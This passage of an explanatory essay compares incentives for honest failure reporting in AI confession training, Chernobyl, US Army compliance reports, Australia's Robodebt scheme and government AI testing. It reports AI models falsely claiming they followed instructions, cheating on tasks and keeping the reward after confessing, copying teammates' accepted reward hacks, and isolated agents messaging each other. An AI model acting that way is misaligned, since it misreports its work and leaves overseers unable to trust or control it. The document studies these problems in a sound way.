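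The truth may also stop being the easiest thing for a model to say. A model can falsely claim "I followed all the instructions," which is easier than constructing an elaborate false story, and checking that claim can be as hard as checking the original work. Training favors honesty only while the model is poor at predicting which denials the scorer will accept, and more capable models may predict this better. OpenAI used little computing power and data in these experiments and calls them a proof of concept, so they don't show whether confessions would stay honest with much more training.

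### More generous than immunity for pilots

Like reporting immunity for pilots, confession training separates the report from the penalty, but it also rewards the model for reporting. Barak and colleagues compare a confession to an anonymous tip line that pays informers, where a model that turns itself in collects the reward and keeps whatever it gained by cheating.

In the programming example, a model that cheats and confesses can expect a reward of 0.5 from the task and 0.9 from the confession, for a total of 1.4. If a model that makes an honest attempt also gets 0.9 for an honest report, it can expect a total of only 1.0. Cheating therefore still has the higher expected reward, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it. Failing to prevent it could be harmful. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned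 to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

A developer may therefore be tempted to take away the task reward whenever a model confesses to cheating, but this would train the model to deny it. Suppose a model has cheated and earned 1 on the task. If the rewards are kept separate, it can expect a total of 1.9 for confessing and 1.5 for denying. If confessing loses it the task reward, it can expect 0.9 for confessing and still 1.5 for denying. The developer can safely use confessions to find flaws in the scoring and fix them for the future, much as NASA uses pilots' reports to find hazards.

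Confessions have one clear advantage over NASA's system, which depends on pilots deciding to file a report. A developer can demand a confession from the model after every answer, though the model can still leave things out.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

A model has no salary, promotion or friendships to lose. The rewards that shape it come mostly during training, and it usually faces no penalty when it later reports a failed test to a researcher. It may still hide the failure because training made that behavior common. A manager at Nokia who stopped shouting might have heard more bad news within months, as staff learned that it was safe to speak. But a researcher's calm reaction to bad news won't change a model unless the developer also changes its training.

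*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Telling the models not to cheat, and warning them that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Threats may therefore reduce cheating even though a model has no career to lose, but the experiment did not test whether models became more willing to admit cheating.

A company can also run thousands of copies of the same model, which makes second opinions less useful. Suppose a model overlooks a certain kind of fault 10 percent of the time, and two more copies check its work. If their errors are independent, all three miss the fault 0.1 percent of the time. If they all miss the same instances, the researcher gets three mistaken reports that all is well 10 percent of the time. Managers on separate chains of command create the same problem when they all believe the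 same rumor. Where models report to other models, losses of information can also compound from one step to the next.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see each other's submissions. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still did. Of the agents who had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, compared with 32 percent of those who had not seen one. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, but only 2 percent of the rest did.

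Passing a check by cheating is in effect a false report of success, so these results suggest that one false report can lead to many. They also suggest that catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading if other agents can still see it. Employees who see a colleague penalized usually become more careful, but many of these agents copied what the reviewer had rejected. Agents also communicate outside experiments. Faisal reports that in the July incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

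Identical copies make honesty easier to measure. A company can put a model through the same failed test a thousand times to see how often it reports the failure, which would be impossible with an engineer. Any correction then reaches every copy. The measurement is useful only if the model reports as honestly in ordinary work as it does in tests. Partly for this reason, Barak and colleagues want to include confessions in all of a model's reinforcement training, so that it does not learn to be honest only in exercises that look like safety tests.

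## How secrecy and rank affect reporting in government programs, including AI

Governments classify some information, which means only people with a security clearance and a need for it in their work may see it. Classification can stop a warning even where nobody is afraid to give one. A government engineer can report a failed test honestly, for example, but the law may forbid her to show the result to the operators at another site who most need it. A superior who stops punishing bad news will hear more of it, but those operators still won't be allowed to read the report.

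Secrecy also gives people more reason to hide failures. If the engineer's faulty heater switch were part of a secret weapon, fewer people could look at her records. If that cut the chance of discovery from 20 to 5 percent, the average harm to her from concealment would fall from 6 to 1.5. The harm from reporting might rise above 10, since an angry superior could cast doubt on her clearance, which she needs to do her job.

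### What Soviet designers knew about the Chernobyl reactor

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers reviewed the causes in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, and found two serious faults in the reactor's RBMK design.

One fault was that steam could speed up the reaction. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep a reactor going, so when water in an RBMK turned to steam, the power could rise and produce more steam. The other fault was in the control rods, which operators lower into the reactor to slow or stop it. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, there was 1.25 meters of water below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite replaced this water and absorbed fewer neutrons, so an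 emergency shutdown could begin by raising the power at the bottom of the reactor. If operators had left the equivalent of only seven rods inside, the shutdown system would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

Specialists had found signs of both faults years earlier:

| When | What specialists learned | What reached Chernobyl's operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1976 | After an accident at the Leningrad plant, the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, called for an additional, faster shutdown system | Not the real cause. Officially, one fuel channel had a manufacturing defect |
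| 1980 | The design institute listed conditions that made the reactor less stable, including too few rods inside it | No explanation of the danger |
| Late 1983 | Startup tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and on the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded, showed that lowering the rods could raise the power | No explanation of the danger |
| February 1984 | The design institute told all RBMK plants that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw fully | No new rule and no explanation |

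Secrecy best explains the silence about Leningrad. The ministry that investigated that accident also built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, while a different ministry ran Chernobyl. In a 1991 report reprinted in the IAEA volume, a Soviet commission found the official explanation unconvincing and concluded that the people in charge of running RBMK plants had not learned the real causes. The international advisers attributed this to a lack of communication between operating organizations, which is a broader problem than classification.

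The rod fault differs because the plants did receive notice of it. The chief designer recommended a limit on withdrawing rods and promised design changes, but never made the changes, and the limit never entered the operating rules. The advisers thought many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. This resembles the shared belief that Diane Vaughan found at NASA more than deliberate concealment. The limit was also a poor remedy, since operators could have obeyed it with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the reactor.

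Chernobyl's operators had a rule that they must shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. The computer that calculated this figure was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators broke the rule, but they thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it, so the operator who pressed the emergency button had good reason to expect the reactor to stop.

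The Soviet authorities then punished people who had lacked the information. Soviet scientists told an international meeting in August 1986 that the staff had caused the accident by breaking rules, and the advisers at first accepted this. A court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test, to ten years in prison. Western analysts appear to have been the first to suggest publicly that the rods had made the accident worse, and Soviet experts did not acknowledge it until 1987. Secrecy made it easier for the designers to hide their own failure. Yet the authorities had announced the main technical remedies within a month and a half of the accident, and the Soviet commission took this as evidence that the designers already understood the problem.

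In their 1992 review, the advisers shifted much of the blame to the design, though they still considered the operators' actions badly judged. The operators did not know about the rod fault, so even if they could have spoken without fear, they would not have prevented the accident by reporting it.

### Why more required reports produced more false ones

Much of what army officers report to their superiors is routine and unclassified, so rank affects these reports more than secrecy does. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired officers at the US Army War College, describe how US Army officers came to submit false reports habitually. They talked with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders and Pentagon staff.

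The Army required more of its companies than they had time to do. A War College study in 2002 found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all the required training and paperwork while preparing to deploy.

Commanders could rarely admit this. One officer explained that a commander who truthfully reported 85 percent would look like the only one who had fallen short. He would have trained his soldiers no worse than his colleagues had, so any penalty would punish him for reporting the truth. Cuts in the size of the Army made officers even less willing to stand out.

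Most of the officers at first denied ever giving a false report, but after about 20 minutes they usually described "checking the box". In one squad of nine, the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone would have a certificate. One unit met its quarterly requirement for training on sexual assault by gathering the platoons around a radio and telling them not to touch girls. A captain reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if anyone ordered him to move them.

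The people who received such figures often knew they were wrong, as in Soviet plan fraud. "We don't trust our compliance data," a Pentagon staff officer said. One brigade commander's report was due on Friday, so his battalions reported on Thursday and their companies on Wednesday. The companies therefore had to describe things that had not happened yet.

Extra requirements led to more false reports partly because officers had no time to meet them all, but Wong and Gerras also think that officers became numb to signing untrue statements after doing it repeatedly. In Afghanistan and Iraq, units had to prepare an illustrated summary, or storyboard, for every contact with the enemy. Some officers stopped reporting contacts to avoid the work, and a captain who had four hours between missions began reusing old storyboards. As a result, headquarters learned less about the enemy from a rule intended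 to keep it better informed. The same officers said that they sent prompt, accurate reports when troops were under fire or needed evacuation, because they could see what those reports were for.

When every company reports 100 percent, a general can't tell which one skipped chemical weapons training and which one skipped something trivial. Officers believed they lied only about trivial things, but they disagreed about what was trivial. Some thought it acceptable not to report that a soldier had fired a weapon by accident, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline.

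Wong and Gerras did not count false reports, so their study shows how false reporting worked but not how common it was. Their claim that most officers routinely lie is based on conversations. They cite a 1970 War College study that had also found inaccurate reporting throughout the Army, so the problem is older than online courses and slide presentations.

Wong and Gerras recommend that one central authority weigh each new requirement against the time available, that commanders accept honest reports of 85 percent compliance, and that the Army check minor matters by sampling instead of asking for signatures. Accepting 85 percent would reduce the penalty for an honest report, and sampling would raise the chance of catching a false one. They did not test either remedy.

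### How a legal warning about Robodebt disappeared

Rank and secrecy together affected reporting in Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to recover welfare payments. It used simple arithmetic called income averaging, not machine learning. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits and correctly reports no income. Averaging spreads the $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and to owe money. The scheme recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS's *Legal advice showed the robodebt scheme needed changes to proceed*.

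Human Services designed and ran the scheme, and Social Services was responsible for policy. In November 2014 Social Services received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. A royal commission later found no evidence that Social Services had passed this advice to Human Services at the time. Early in 2015 Social Services did tell Human Services that the law would have to change.

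The warning reached a brief for the social services minister, Scott Morrison, but was missing from the proposal that went to Cabinet. Two inquiries have disagreed about who was to blame. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that Morrison knew Social Services had called for a change in the law. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten Question Time transcript* records Bill Shorten, a minister from the rival party, reading out that finding in Parliament. The proposal reversed the legal position without explanation, and Holmes thought Morrison should not have accepted this without asking more questions.

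Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), investigated Morrison and five officials and cleared him and three of the officials of corrupt conduct. Scott Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* quotes a favorable passage from the report, in which the deputy commissioner writes that Morrison was entitled to rely on his department and that both departments, particularly Social Services, had failed to tell ministers that the law had to change. The NACC also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

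Both inquiries accept that the proposal misled Cabinet about the law. According to SBS, Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, stayed silent because Morrison wanted the scheme and the government could not achieve the planned savings without it. Campbell was one of the officials the NACC cleared. If Holmes is right, nobody needed to threaten her because she knew what her minister wanted to hear, like the employees in Prendergast's model who know their boss's opinion before they give their own.

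Some officials did object. Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, expressed reservations in 2014 (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Other public servants told the royal commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service. A later inquiry found that 12 officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Campbell's breaches included creating a culture that kept people from properly raising problems, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

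Officials had several more chances to correct the mistake:

- In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme. The NACC found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled that investigation. In-house lawyers also wrote advice that contradicted the advice of 2014, and the department used it to reassure the Ombudsman, as Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, describes.
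- In 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version.
- In 2019 a Melbourne woman, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in court. Human Services had by then received advice from a government solicitor that the scheme was probably unlawful. It dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling, and the scheme continued for months, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

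The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the government ended it in 2020. Lawyers had given a written warning before the scheme began, but it took five years to have any effect.

People who received debt notices could not read that warning, because governments keep legal advice and Cabinet papers confidential even when no military secrets are involved. The people with the strongest reason to object therefore did not know that the government's own lawyers agreed with them. Holmes proposed repealing the rule that exempts Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests, so that officials would have to justify keeping each one secret.

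Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would make a missing warning easier to notice. Any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law would have to accompany the proposal to Cabinet. Officials would have three months to finalize a draft legal opinion or record why they had not. A minister who sees no legal advice attached can ask for it, but this safeguard still depends on the minister wanting to know.

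### Classified tests and contractors' reports on AI

Government AI programs also separate the people who find a fault from those who need to hear about it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tests Anthropic's models to see whether they could help someone build one. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 documentation for Claude Opus 4 that the agency shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, to protect nuclear secrets. This restriction is reasonable because a full list of dangerous answers would itself be dangerous, but it means the people who train the model may not learn exactly which answers failed.

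So far this resembles Chernobyl only in structure, because the agency and the company work together on safeguards, whereas Soviet designers gave the operators no explanation. Restricted results will probably sometimes lead developers to fix the wrong thing or to think a fault less serious than the testers do.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Several agencies can now use the same model, as several Soviet plants used the same reactor design. If one agency discovers during classified work that a model invents details in intelligence summaries, the others may learn of it late, or only in terms too vague to act on.

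Contractors also know more about their AI models than the officials who buy them. A company that reports a fault may lose the next contract, so it faces punishment for failure even if the officials welcome honesty. Levitt and Snyder's model suggests paying for the warning, for instance by guaranteeing a contractor part of its fee if it recommends stopping. Without such a payment, contractors would probably report mainly the faults that the agency is likely to discover anyway. Programs built inside government can go wrong in the same way, as Robodebt did.

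Civilian agencies have had trouble reporting what AI they use. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had compiled under a presidential order. Fifteen of the lists contained incomplete or inaccurate entries. These errors support Wong and Gerras's point that requiring a report does not ensure an accurate one, but they are not evidence of fear, because confusion about the instructions could explain many of them. The order exempted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, where outsiders have the fewest other ways to find out what AI is in use.

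### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In 1983 Congress created the post of director of operational test and evaluation at the Pentagon to find out whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The director reports directly to the defense secretary and to Congress, not through the officials who buy the weapons. A major weapon cannot enter full production until the director has reported on its tests. In the terms of the Boeing case, the director is an inspector whose career does not depend on the people inspected.

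In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff, and to stop using contractors. His memo called the work he was cutting redundant and not required by law. Five months earlier the office had issued a manual on testing weapons that use AI.

The cut is documented, but its effect on reporting is a prediction. With half the staff, the office may find fewer of the faults that contractors hide, and contractors may then report fewer faults because they are less likely to be caught.

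Detection may not fall much, because the office could concentrate on the riskiest programs and the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test agencies. But those agencies answer to the heads of the services that want the weapons. Secrecy also limits the office. It issued its report for 2021 in a public version and a fuller one for officials and Congress, so independent engineers could not check all its findings.

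### Where staff with clearances can take a warning

An employee who gives classified test results to a newspaper risks prison, however serious the danger they reveal. The whistleblower laws for company staff do not remove that risk. She can lawfully report the results to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, and in some circumstances to Congress.

Employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to Congress mainly under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. They first take it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and send it to the head of the agency. The head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the person reporting it can approach the committees directly, but must first tell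 the inspector general and follow the agency head's instructions on handling secrets.

The law covers serious problems in intelligence activities as well as crimes, so it is broader than most protection for private employees, but it excludes differences of opinion about policy. If an analyst warns that her agency relies too heavily on an AI model, her superiors may call the warning a difference of opinion.

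A superior can also hold up a complaint on its way to Congress, as happened in 2019. An intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival, and the inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, on advice from the Justice Department, did not forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. The committees obtained it later that month because the inspector general was willing to tell them that a complaint existed and had not been forwarded.

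Employees of most defense contractors have separate protection if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general or a member of Congress, but it does not cover work for the intelligence agencies. Retaliation through a security clearance is also hard to undo. A presidential directive of 2012 and later laws prohibit it, but since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts have generally declined to review whether an agency was right to revoke a clearance. As a result, an employee can be unable to return to her job even after her warning is found to be correct.

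### What governments can be made to disclose

Governments also face inquiries that companies seldom do. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, but the royal commission on Robodebt needed no invitation. It issued 200 notices demanding information and 180 demanding documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). These powers mattered because there was little direct evidence of what had happened, as the Royal Commission explained. It reconstructed events from e-mails and briefs officials had written at the time.

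Legislatures can also demand testimony and withhold money, and some of their members can read classified reports. A court ended Robodebt when the departments would not. A government may therefore find it harder than a company to hide a failure in the long run.

These powers mostly take effect after the harm is done. Nearly nine years passed between the first legal advice on Robodebt and the royal commission's report, and the commission existed only because a new government had promised one. Officials can also remove the people who hold these powers, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

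Forcing people to talk can make it harder to punish them. The NACC took evidence from more than 40 witnesses and concluded that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct, but it did not refer either of them to prosecutors. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions in the investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial. The remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt.
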